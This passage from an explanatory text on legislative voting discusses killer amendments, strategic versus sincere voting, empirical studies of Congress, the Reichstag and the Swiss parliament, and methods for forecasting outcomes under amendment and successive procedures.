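In 2003, Evans and three co-authors had already found such a count for the school bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, it listed a substantial number of southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" on a straight vote on the bill, enough for the bill to pass easily. Evans's team concluded that the House did have a cycle and that Powell's amendment killed the bill.

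This seems to us the best evidence on the first condition, since the whips privately asked members the question that never reached a floor vote. But it is still a poll, and a Democrat who didn't want to quarrel with the leadership might have said "leaning yes" and then voted no. The count also covers only one party. We therefore consider the cycle probable but not proved.

Mackie's other objection is more to Riker's explanation than to the cycle. When the same issues came to a vote in 1957, members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 now did. If their constituents had made such a vote impossible in 1956, it is hard to see why they allowed it a year later. Mackie concludes that this destroys Riker's second version. The change looks more like what happened in the laboratory when committees met repeatedly with the same preferences. It also fits poorly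 with the view that the bill never had a majority, because voting against an amendment you like in order to save a bill makes sense only if you think the bill can pass.

### Searching fifty years of House votes

One case can't show how often amendments kill bills. Earlier scholars had mostly come across their examples by accident, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins systematically searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004.

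| Stage of the search | Measures left |
|---|---|
| Defeated on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| Amended by a recorded vote before the defeat | 26 |
| Issues at stake fit a killer | 20 |
| Voting patterns fit a killer | 8 |
| Contemporary accounts fit a killer | at most 5 |

The third and fourth rows depend on NOMINATE, a statistical method that uses members' voting records to place them on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together. A killer amendment brings in a second issue, so both dimensions should help explain the final vote. If the same dimension explains both votes, the amendment probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. Six of the 26 measures failed this test or showed no clear pattern on the amendment.

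Finocchiaro and Jenkins then compared the two votes on each of the remaining 20 bills. They expected the map to predict ballots less well on the amendment than on the final vote, because some members would be sophisticated and others sincere on the amendment, while everyone has reason to be sincere on the final vote. In the Powell case, the map correctly predicted 78.5% of ballots on the amendment and 86.7% on the bill. They also compared the lines on the map that best separate yes from no in each vote. These lines should point in clearly different directions if the amendment has split the House along a new issue, and in the Powell case the angle between them was about 30 degrees.

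The first comparison is weak evidence of sophisticated voting, since the map may also fit badly when members vote sincerely on an issue that cuts across the usual divisions. Finocchiaro and Jenkins didn't apply the comparison mechanically. They kept a 1983 abortion amendment under consideration even though the map predicted the vote on it slightly better than the vote on the bill.

Seven bills besides the school bill reached the last stage. For each, the researchers read the *Congressional Record* and press reports, looking for an amendment that split the majority party over an issue voters cared about and could easily understand. They conclude that four of the seven bills likely had killer amendments, though their accounts seem to us to clearly support only three. In 1974, amendments on the pay of sugar workers led Republicans to withdraw their support for a sugar bill. In 1977, the House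 added defence spending to a budget resolution, and liberals stopped supporting it. In 1983, liberal Democrats stopped supporting an appropriations bill after an amendment barred the use of health-benefit funds for abortions unless the mother's life was in danger.

We can roughly check these cases by counting how many opponents of the amended measure would have had to support it for it to pass.

| Measure | Final vote | Switches needed to pass |
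|---|---|---|
| School construction, 1956 | 194–224 | 16 |
| Sugar program, 1974 | 175–209 | 18 |
| Budget targets, 1977 | 84–320 | 119 |
| Treasury and postal appropriations, 1983 | 141–259 | 60 |

For the amendment to have been a killer, the original measure must have had at least that many more supporters than the amended one. That is easy to believe of the sugar bill. The original appropriations bill would have needed at least 60 more supporters, and one member said at the time that the bill would have passed with the votes of the pro-choice side. The original budget resolution would have needed at least 119 more, but Finocchiaro and Jenkins themselves say that Republicans were unlikely to support a Democratic budget in the first place. The House had also added several other amendments to that resolution. We would therefore put less weight on the budget resolution than on the other three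 cases.

Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, started with amendments that someone had called killers rather than with dead bills, and found 76 in the Congresses of 1993 to 1996. Wilkerson used archives to trace what happened to each bill and tested for strategic voting, using NOMINATE to measure members' preferences. Successful killer amendments and identifiable strategic votes were both extremely rare, and Wilkerson could not attribute any bill's defeat to the amendment. The two searches agree for the years they both cover, since none of Finocchiaro and Jenkins's 26 measures dates from that period.

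Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, asked why any of these attempts succeed. Scholars had already identified the Powell amendment, the Wilmot Proviso and the DePew amendment. Jenkins and Munger added two cases from the years after the Civil War, the Sumner amendment and an amendment to a bill funding the College of William and Mary. All five amendments were about race, and Jenkins and Munger give the second of the two explanations above. Everyone had an opinion on race and could follow a vote on it, so members didn't dare vote against the amendment for tactical reasons. The college's bill is unusually informative because Congress voted on it in its original form two months after the amendment had killed it. The other cases are less certain, and Mackie disputes Riker's readings of the DePew amendment and the Wilmot Proviso in separate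 chapters.

At most five of the 26 measures that the House amended and then defeated appear to have been defeated because of a killer amendment, so a killer is an unlikely explanation if we know only that a bill was amended and then defeated. But the low count gives little evidence about whether members vote sincerely or sophisticatedly. Killers would be rare if cycles were rare, but also if cycles were common and members routinely voted the amendments down. They would also be rare in the record if leaders kept them off the floor. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that all their likely cases come from before the mid-1980s, when the majority party began to restrict amendments more tightly. Some attempts are also missing from the record because, until the reforms of the early 1970s, the House took no recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, where it considers most of them.

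At least one study of Congress finds sophisticated voting. In *Sophisticated Voting in Supermajoritarian Settings*, Volden (1998) studied votes held under the threat of a veto or a filibuster, when a bill may need more than a simple majority to become law. A member may then have to choose between a bill they prefer and a weaker one that can survive. Volden rejected sincere voting and found support for sophisticated voting in the House's votes on the 1989 minimum wage increase, even where voting that way had drawbacks for the member. This is evidence against the idea that members of Congress always vote for their favourite option, although the case didn't involve a killer amendment.

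### A killer motion in the Reichstag

The voting order can also stop a killer amendment. *A Nazi "Killer" Amendment* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2018) compares the effects such an amendment can have under the amendment and successive procedures when preferences are single-peaked. In its three-voter example, a is now a more radical version of the bill b.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
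|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | b | a |
| 2 | b | q | a |
| 3 | a | b | q |

Without amendment a, the bill b beats the status quo q by two votes to one. Voter 1 then proposes a, the option voter 1 likes least. Under the successive procedure with b first, sincere voters reject b because only voter 2 likes it best, and q then beats a. The killer amendment has defeated the bill even though majority preferences contain no cycle. If a comes up first instead, only voter 3 supports it and b then beats q, so proposing a does not help voter 1.

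Voters who look ahead may still defeat the bill if they are unsure of each other's preferences. Suppose voter 1 thinks each of the others is equally likely to lean towards q or a. Voter 1's ballot decides the vote on b only if one colleague likes b best and the other does not. Rejecting b then leads to q unless both colleagues prefer a to q, which has a probability of one in four. So voter 1 does better to reject b unless it is worth at least three-quarters as much as q, on a scale where a is worth nothing. If voter 3 reasons the same way about a, the two of them defeat b, each hoping to win the next vote.

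In the real case, from July 1928, Hermann Müller had formed a German government from parties with 301 of the Reichstag's 491 seats, but some of those parties would only tolerate the government, not declare confidence in it. The coalition therefore proposed a mild motion approving the government's declarations. The Communists and the conservative DNVP each moved no confidence. The Nazi party, which had 12 seats, then proposed a motion of full confidence, though everyone knew it would vote against its own motion.

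The Reichstag used the successive procedure and by custom voted on the most far-reaching motion first. The Nazis followed this custom when they proposed voting on full confidence, then toleration, then no confidence. This order would have been harmless in an ordinary decision, like the order that starts with a in the example. But the Weimar constitution was unclear about what happened if a confidence motion failed, and Gustav Stresemann's second cabinet had fallen after such a defeat in 1923. Rejecting full confidence might therefore have brought down the government before the Reichstag could vote on tolerating it.

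Paul Löbe, the Social Democratic president of the Reichstag, proposed to break with custom and take the toleration motion first. The Reichstag rejected the Nazis' order by 266 votes to 131 and then passed the toleration motion by 261 to 134. The Communists and the DNVP voted for the Nazis' order, and the coalition parties opposed it almost unanimously.

The second of these votes is not evidence of foresight, because the coalition parties would have supported toleration in any case. The first is better evidence, because nobody has a sincere preference between two orders of the same motions. Members care about the order only because it can affect the outcome, so a vote on the order often gives an outside observer better evidence of strategic thinking than a vote on the motions. It does not show that all 400 members worked through the consequences. Because they voted by party, it was enough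 for their leaders to do so, and that is also enough for predicting the result.

### Asking members what they want

Researchers who studied the Bundestag's abortion vote had to infer members' favourite options from their ballots, assuming that the ballots were sincere. In *Strategic behavior in parliament*, Bütikofer and Hug (2015) instead used detailed information, largely from a survey, on Swiss members' preferences over the options in two bills that parliament adopted, one on connecting the country to the high-speed rail network and one on an incentive tax. They could therefore compare each ballot with both the member's sincere preference and the member's preference between the sophisticated equivalents, which are the results that the two sides of the vote would lead to. They found that members behaved strategically, but with less foresight than the theory assumes.

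The figures in the web appendix to *Strategic behavior in parliament* show how much less. The number in brackets in the next table is how many ballots one would predict correctly by guessing that everyone cast the more common vote.

| Vote | Correct using the sincere preference | Correct using the preference between equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rail, second vote | 74 of 96 (66) | 66 of 93 (66) |
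| Incentive tax, fifth from last | 83 of 95 (61) | 65 of 97 (65) |

On its own, the preference between equivalents predicted ballots no better than the guess in either vote. In the rail vote, it helped when combined with the sincere preference, and the two together predicted 81 of 93 ballots correctly. But it no longer helped once the model also included the left-right position of the member's party. The most direct evidence of strategic voting is that a measure of members' strategic incentive had a positive effect in both votes. Both estimates are less than twice their standard error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

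Some of the ballots fit neither model. In almost every vote on the incentive tax, the sophisticated equivalents were the same as the options on the ballot, so a strategic member had no reason to vote against a sincere preference. In the second vote from the end, 94 of 101 surveyed members voted for the option they preferred. But one vote earlier, 31 of the 35 who preferred a proposal by their colleague Wäfler voted against it. The appendix suggests that they already knew the committee majority's version would win. If so, they were abandoning a proposal that had no chance, which isn't sophisticated voting in Farquharson's sense, and a researcher who counted insincere ballots as strategic would have misclassified theirs.

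In another, even stranger tax vote, 32 of the 45 surveyed members who preferred the majority's proposal voted against it, and the surveyed members as a whole opposed it by 75 to 17. Yet the proposal passed by a large margin. If both results are correct, members outside the survey must have voted very differently from those in it, and we wouldn't draw any conclusions from this vote.

Party affects votes more than either the sincere or the sophisticated voting model allows for. Members had no reason to vote strategically on the final vote on the rail bill, but their own preferences correctly predicted only 64 of 94 votes. Adding the positions of their parties and voters raised this to 74, and the effect of the members' own preferences almost vanished. A forecaster who knows how each party will vote may not need to know much about its individual members.

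People surveyed after a vote may adjust what they say they wanted to fit how they voted, so the appendix repeats some of the analysis with only the members who answered before the votes. For the tax vote in the table, these members' sincere preferences correctly predicted 20 of 25 ballots, while the guess would have got 16 right. The pattern still holds, though this group is very small.

### When strategic voters look sincere

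Most studies of legislatures have no survey of members' preferences and have to estimate them from votes. This is circular if the question is whether members vote according to their preferences. Wilkerson uses NOMINATE, which estimates members' positions by assuming they vote sincerely, and looks for votes that don't fit those positions. Finocchiaro and Jenkins do the same. This method may detect an occasional strategic vote. But if members always vote strategically in the same direction, their estimated positions will reflect that, and their strategic votes will fit.

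Even knowing legislators' preferences might not be enough to tell whether their votes are sincere or sophisticated. *Sophisticated Sincerity* (Austen-Smith 1987) assumes that members have complete information, use the amendment procedure, and act strategically both when they set the agenda and when they vote on it. Under these assumptions, sophisticated voting produces the same ballots as sincere voting.

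This can happen in the 99-member assembly. The 35 like the amended bill best, but if everyone is sophisticated, they gain nothing by moving the amendment, because the assembly would vote it down and pass the original bill, just as it would have done without the amendment. If they therefore don't move it, the only vote is between the bill and the status quo, and the bill passes by 75 to 24. Everyone votes for the option they prefer, so an observer sees no strategic voting, even though the 35 were acting strategically when they decided not to move the amendment.

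We can extend this to longer agendas with the Shepsle–Weingast shortcut. Suppose nobody proposes an innocuous option, one that never gets its own position in the sequence. Every option left on the agenda then beats all those after it. Whichever option wins the first vote will go on to win the rest, so each side of that vote leads to the option named on it, and the same holds at every later vote. A sophisticated member and a sincere one with the same ranking will cast the same ballots throughout. The first option even looks like a Condorcet winner, although it may only be one because nobody proposed the option that would have beaten it. (This is an illustration of the idea and not Austen-Smith's proof.)

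Real legislatures don't fully meet these assumptions. If all House members had known everything and cared only about the final outcome, nobody would have had a reason to move most of Wilkerson's 76 amendments. Presumably some sponsors misjudged their colleagues, and others wanted to put their colleagues on record or show their own voters where they stood. Still, the result is a good reason not to use the number of insincere votes to measure how strategic a legislature is. We would expect a low number from members who never look ahead, and also from members who look far enough ahead to deal with the problem before the voting starts.

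Sincere and sophisticated legislators behave differently once something disturbs the agenda. If a member unexpectedly gets the floor and moves a killer amendment, sincere legislators will adopt it and lose the bill, while sophisticated ones will vote it down. A forecaster who has only the earlier roll calls can't tell which will happen. Private whip counts may help, as may past votes on the order of business or on a bill that came back after an amendment had killed it.

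## Forecasting with mixed or uncertain voters

Few committees or legislatures fit either pure model. Only some members look ahead, and those who do may misjudge their colleagues. A forecaster can often predict the winner anyway by counting how many members would have to vote differently to change the outcome.

In the 99-member assembly, only the 35 members who rank the amended bill (a) first, the original bill (b) second and the status quo (q) third vote differently under the two models. If all 35 vote sincerely, a wins the first vote by 59 to 40 and then loses to q. Each of them who looks ahead moves one vote from a to b. If nine do so, a still wins by 50 to 49, but if ten do, b wins by 50 to 49 and then passes. The forecast therefore depends on whether at least ten of the 35 will vote against an amendment they like.

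### The flipping number

We can define the *flipping number* as the smallest number of far-sighted members who change the sincere result. For three options in a cycle, it is half the margin of the sincere first vote, rounded up. The margin here is 19, so the flipping number is 10. Under the successive procedure it is 15, because option a has only 35 of the 50 votes it needs to pass at once. Of the 24 members who rank the options q, a, b, 15 would have to vote for a to avoid b.

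Some assemblies also have members who rank the options q, b, a and, if they look ahead, vote for a to defeat the bill. Each of them cancels one far-sighted member who switches to b. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, calls this counterbalancing and notes that in large groups, some members usually have reason to vote strategically for an option and others against it. The forecaster should then subtract the number who vote strategically for a from the number who switch to b, and compare the result with the flipping number.

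If each of the 35 members looks ahead independently of the others, we can turn an estimate of how many do so into a probability.

| Chance that each of the 35 looks ahead | Chance that at least ten do, so that b wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 40% | 94% |

A small change in the first column almost reverses the forecast. But members of a party rarely decide independently. If all 35 follow one leader who has a 40% chance of looking ahead, b has a 40% chance of winning, not 94%. Finding out who advises the 35 may be more useful than refining the estimate for each of them.

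With three options, everyone votes sincerely at the last vote, so the number of far-sighted voters doesn't affect which option finally wins after each possible result of the first vote. With four options, it can. In the four-option example, voter 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them w, x, y, z; and voter 3 ranks them x, y, z, w. The agenda order is x, w, z, y. Suppose that far-sighted voters know which voters aren't far-sighted.

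| Who looks ahead | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | y |
| Voter 1 only | w |
| Voter 2 only | x |
| Voter 3 only | y |
| Everybody | w |

Voter 2 foresees that if w wins the first vote, the others will replace it with z, which will then lose to y. Voter 2 therefore votes for x instead of w, voter 2's favourite, and helps x win all three votes. Neither the purely sincere model nor the purely sophisticated one predicts x. If voter 2 wrongly assumed that voter 1 would also look ahead, voter 2 would vote for w and y would win. On a longer agenda, the forecaster needs to know which members look ahead and whether they think the others do too.

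A method from Bredereck and colleagues' *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* gives a quick lower limit for long agendas. It adds k voters who may vote any way they like to an assembly of sincere members. The forecaster goes through the options in voting order and keeps a list of those that could have survived so far with the k voters' help. A new option joins the list if these voters could help it beat at least one option already there, and a listed option stays if they could help it beat the new one. The forecaster raises k until the final list contains a second option.

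In the 99-member assembly this takes 20 added voters, twice the flipping number, because a member who switches sides also takes a vote away from the other side. At least half as many existing members would therefore have to switch. In 314 real sets of rankings, Bredereck and colleagues found that changing the winner of the amendment procedure required adding voters equal to about 22% of the group on average with up to eight options, and about 39% with nine or more. The assembly's figure, about 20%, is ordinary by comparison. The number of far-sighted members actually needed may be much higher, since added voters can have any motive, while existing members switch only if it serves them.

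### Enelow's rule for members who are unsure

So far, the far-sighted members have known how the final vote would go. James Enelow's 1981 model allows them to be unsure. Suppose one of the 35 values a at 1, q at 0, and b at v, which is between 0 and 1. Let p be the member's estimate of the chance that a would pass at the final vote, and r the estimate for b. The member's expected value is p if a wins the first vote and r × v if b wins. The member therefore votes for a when p is greater than r × v, and for b when it is smaller. If the two are equal, Lehtinen assumes a sincere vote.

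Suppose the member thinks a has a 30% chance of passing and b an 80% chance, and values b half as much as a. Then a first-vote win for a is worth 0.3 and a win for b is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the member votes for b. If b were worth only a quarter as much as a, a win for b would be worth 0.2 and the member would vote for a. The member is indifferent when b is worth p/r = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as much as a.

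Both pure models are special cases of this rule. If the member is certain that a would fail and b would pass, p is 0 and r is 1, and the member votes for b however little it is worth. If p and r are equal, the member always votes for a. Lehtinen points out that even members who look ahead all vote sincerely if they give each side of every possible final vote an even chance.

The forecaster can combine the rule with the flipping number. Suppose the 35 voters agree about p and r, and their values for b are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

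| p | r | Votes for b if v is above | Members who switch | First vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 31 | b, 71 to 28 | b |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 22 | b, 62 to 37 | b |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 9 | a, 50 to 49 | q |

In the last row, the 35 overestimate the chances of the amended bill, which would lose by 64 to 35, and because of this mistake they lose the original bill by one vote. The other two groups vote sincerely in every row. The 40 always do, because they rank q between the other two options. The 24 would switch from a to b only if they thought a much more likely to pass than b.

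Under this rule, a Condorcet winner can also lose, although it would win under both pure models. In one of Lehtinen's examples, relabelled here, voters 1 and 2 value b at 1, a at 0.9 and q at 0. Voter 3 values a at 1, q at 0.9 and b at 0. Option b beats both of the others by two votes to one. But suppose all three voters think that a has a 90% chance of beating q and b has a 70% chance. For voters 1 and 2, a first-vote win for a is worth 0.81 and a win for b only 0.7, so they vote for a, as does voter 3.

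Their beliefs are reasonable, since a would beat q unanimously and b would beat it by only one vote. They give up their favourite because they don't know it would have passed. Voter 3 gains far more than the other two lose. Lehtinen's simulations suggest that this is common, because an option with intense support attracts more strategic votes. Rankings don't show how intense preferences are, so a forecaster who expects members to be uncertain needs at least a rough idea of how much they would mind getting their second choice.

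### When votes and polls reveal information

Enelow's rule takes the beliefs p and r as given. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, by Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Palfrey (1988), examines what happens when members form such beliefs by reasoning about one another. In its model, members know their own preferences but not everyone else's, and each votes as well as possible given how the others would vote. The solution is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which members also update their beliefs consistently when they learn something from a vote.

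Ordeshook and Palfrey found that several standard results then fail. A Condorcet winner is no longer certain to win, so the outcome can fall outside the uncovered set. By the "two-step theorem", any option that sophisticated members would adopt under some long amendment agenda could also be adopted under a two-vote agenda, but this can fail too. Votes that decide nothing, such as straw polls, can also change what the committee adopts.

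The 99-member assembly shows how a straw poll might do this. Suppose the 35 don't know how a would do against q, so the presiding officer holds a straw poll on that pair. If everyone answers honestly, q wins by 64 to 35, and the 35 learn that they should vote for b. The 24 would prefer that the 35 not learn this. If the 24 say they support a, the poll shows a ahead by 59 to 40. If the 35 believe that result, they will vote for the amendment, and the 24 will then help to defeat the amended bill. If the 35 suspect a trick, they will ignore the poll and be no better informed.

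Binding votes can reveal information in the same way. With three options, members can't use what they learn from the first vote, because the second vote is the last and they vote sincerely in it anyway. With four or more options, an early tally may change how members vote later.

It is hard to get numerical forecasts from this model. Lehtinen objects that it assumes members know that only three of the six possible rankings can occur, which fits poorly with the assumption that they are uncertain. Lehtinen also objects to how members in the model reason about decisive votes. A single vote matters only if the others divide evenly, and members treat that even division as a clue to their colleagues' preferences. Lehtinen accepts that members should choose as if their vote were decisive, but argues that they shouldn't revise their beliefs as if it were, because a member who knows little about the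 others can easily end up with a worse result. The laboratory experiment with computer voters also suggests that many people struggle to reason about a decisive vote before it happens.

Kleiner and Moldovanu add that the results depend heavily on the beliefs the analyst assumes. They doubt that anyone could do such an analysis for a parliament with up to eight options and more than 600 members, and the analyst would have to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same votes. We would use Enelow's rule for the calculations, and Ordeshook and Palfrey's results give us a reason to ask what members learned before the vote and from whom. If preferences are single-peaked and every vote is coherent in Kleiner and Moldovanu's sense, the forecaster can skip both steps, because sincere voting is then an equilibrium whatever members believe.

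### Members who care how their vote looks

A member may recognize a strategic vote and still refuse to cast it. In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) start from the Powell amendment, on which some members apparently voted strategically while others, just as able to, did not. They explain the difference by arguing that legislators act in two arenas. In the chamber, legislators care about the result, as in Farquharson's theory. At home, constituents also judge them on the positions they take, which the political scientist Richard Fenno studied. How members vote then depends on what they believe about opinion in both places.

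To add this to Enelow's rule, let d be the chance that a member decides the first vote, and c the burden of having to explain a vote against a. The member switches to b only if d × (r × v − p) is greater than c. In the earlier example, r × v − p is 0.1. If d is 5%, the expected gain is 0.005, so the member stays with a if c is more than 0.5% of a's value. The member bears this burden whether or not their vote is decisive, and in a large assembly it usually isn't.

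Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, describe a more extreme result they published in 2010. Legislators in their model care about both the policy and how they vote and, as in most legislatures, can change their votes after seeing how others voted. In the only equilibrium, everyone ignores the policy and votes as if their own vote could not decide it.

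The 99-member assembly gives some intuition for this. The 35 all want b to win the first vote, but each would rather someone else cast the awkward vote for it. If 11 of them vote for b, any one can go back to a without changing the result. If only ten do, each is decisive, but any of them may still go back to a in the hope that one of the other 25 will vote for b instead.

Groseclose and Milyo found the opposite when members vote one after another in a fixed order and can't change their votes. An option then wins if and only if a majority prefers it as policy. In the assembly, the first 25 of the 35 can vote for a because they know ten more have yet to vote. The last ten vote for b because it would lose if any of them voted for a, and b wins by 50 to 49.

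The US Senate calls its roll in alphabetical order, which offers a possible test of whether senators anticipate later votes. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators early in the alphabet were less likely to vote with most of their party than those at the end. They explain this with a model in which early senators look ahead and leave the votes they would rather not cast to their colleagues.

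Later evidence makes that explanation doubtful. Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, found no such pattern in recent Congresses, in the House, in three state legislatures, or in the Senate with a method better able to detect it. Zelizer also compared senators' votes with their constituents' preferences on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades, and found no case of a senator casting a decisive vote against constituents' wishes. If early senators were leaving the votes their constituents opposed to later senators, we would expect at least a few such cases.

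Votes that can't change policy provide another check. According to *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* (2022), the Republican House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act about once every six weeks during Barack Obama's last six years in office, although repeal had no chance of becoming law. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* reports that members vote in much the same way on such measures as they do when policy is at stake. We would expect this if members always voted as though their votes decided nothing, but also if they simply held the views they expressed, so it doesn't settle whether Groseclose and Milyo are right about why members vote as they do.

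For a public vote on an amendment that constituents follow, we would start with the sincere prediction and look for specific reasons to depart from it. The strict result probably doesn't hold for every member, since some House members apparently voted strategically on the Powell amendment in 1956. We would expect more switching if party leaders ask for it or if few people outside the chamber understand the amendment.

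### Gaps in the preference data

Sometimes the forecaster can't complete the members' rankings. For such cases, Bredereck and colleagues distinguish *possible winners*, options that would win under at least one way of filling the gaps, from *necessary winners*, which would win under every way. Their results concern sincere voting, but the definitions also work for sophisticated voting.

Suppose the forecaster knows how every member of the assembly ranks the alternatives, except whether the 40 who like b best prefer a or q.

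| How many of the 40 prefer a to q | Sincere result | Sophisticated result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | q | b |
| 15 to 40 | a | a |

Neither model gives a necessary winner, but sincere members can't adopt b and sophisticated members can't adopt q. The forecaster should now find out whether 15 of the 40 prefer the amended bill to no bill. If they do, a is the Condorcet winner and the two predictions agree.

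With more options, these questions can be hard to answer. Bredereck and colleagues prove that checking whether an option is a possible winner is NP-complete under both procedures, even when the voting order is fixed. Checking whether an option is in the Banks set is also NP-complete. Under the amendment procedure, checking for a necessary winner is just as hard (coNP-complete).

With a fixed order, a fast test can identify a necessary winner under the successive procedure, meaning an option that wins however the gaps in members' rankings are filled. The forecaster first fills every gap against the option and checks that a majority still ranks it above everything that enters later. The forecaster then takes each earlier option in turn, fills the gaps in that option's favour, and checks that no majority ranks it above everything that enters after it. An option that passes both checks is a necessary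 winner. The test doesn't work for the amendment procedure, where an option may be able to win only if a rival that could beat it loses an earlier vote. Filling a gap in one member's ranking can then help the option in one contest and hurt it in another.

The difficulty comes from lists with many options. For any fixed number of options, Bredereck and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of voters, but they present it only to prove that such a method exists. With four options, their bound already allows for about 1.6 million variables. When parties vote as blocs of different sizes, determining whether an option can win is hard in general, even with three options. But five parties can rank three options in only 7,776 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

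For longer lists, the forecaster can first compare each pair of options separately, assigning every undecided member to one side and then to the other. If the same option wins both times, the undecided members don't affect the result for that pair. If the winner changes, the forecaster follows both results through the tree. The final list will include every possible winner, but it may also include options that couldn't win under any consistent set of rankings.

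Absences can also make a forecast wrong. If 20 of the amendment's 59 sincere supporters stay away, b wins the first vote by 40 to 39 even if everyone votes sincerely. Yang finds that, under both procedures, it is computationally hard in general to determine whether someone could make a chosen option win by persuading a limited number of members to attend or abstain. But Yang also notes that researchers have often solved hard election problems efficiently in experiments on practical cases, so the calculation is still worth trying.

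### Writing the forecast down

A forecast should give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation. For the 99-member assembly, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Voting tree | Amendment procedure with two votes and a simple majority at each |
| Voting order | a, b, q, with no further amendments |
| Preferences | 40 rank b, q, a; 35 rank a, b, q; 24 rank q, a, b |
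| Sincere winner | q |
| Sophisticated winner | b |
| Flipping number | Ten of the 35 |
| Forecast | b 57%, q 43% |

In the last row, the forecaster sees an even chance that the leaders of the 35 will ask them to vote down the amendment, and is confident that at least ten would do so if asked. If the leaders don't ask, each of the 35 has a 20% chance of looking ahead independently, which gives b a 15% chance. The overall chance for b is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 57%. These percentages depend on the preference estimates being correct. A forecaster who doubts the estimates should also assign some probability to a.

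The forecaster should also state which results would show the forecast to be wrong, and what mistake each would suggest. A vote that isn't in the tree points to a mistake about the procedure. If the amended bill passed the final vote, where members have no strategic reason to vote insincerely, the most likely mistake would be in the preference estimates, although some members may have voted to win their constituents' approval.

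The first vote tests the assumptions about foresight. If the rankings are right and everyone votes, subtracting 40 from the votes for b gives the number of the 35 who switched. If a won 59 to 40 after the leaders had asked for votes against it, the forecaster overestimated their influence. Without such a request, the same tally would be no evidence about that influence. It takes a record of many such forecasts, rather than one result, to show whether 57% was the right probability.

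The forecast also depends on the amendment coming to a vote. Austen-Smith's result suggests that sophisticated members of the 35 might never propose it, and the bill would then pass without a vote that could show whether members are sophisticated. The forecaster should record all of these assumptions before the first vote, because afterwards any tally between 59–40 for a and 75–24 for b can be explained by assuming a suitable number of sophisticated members.
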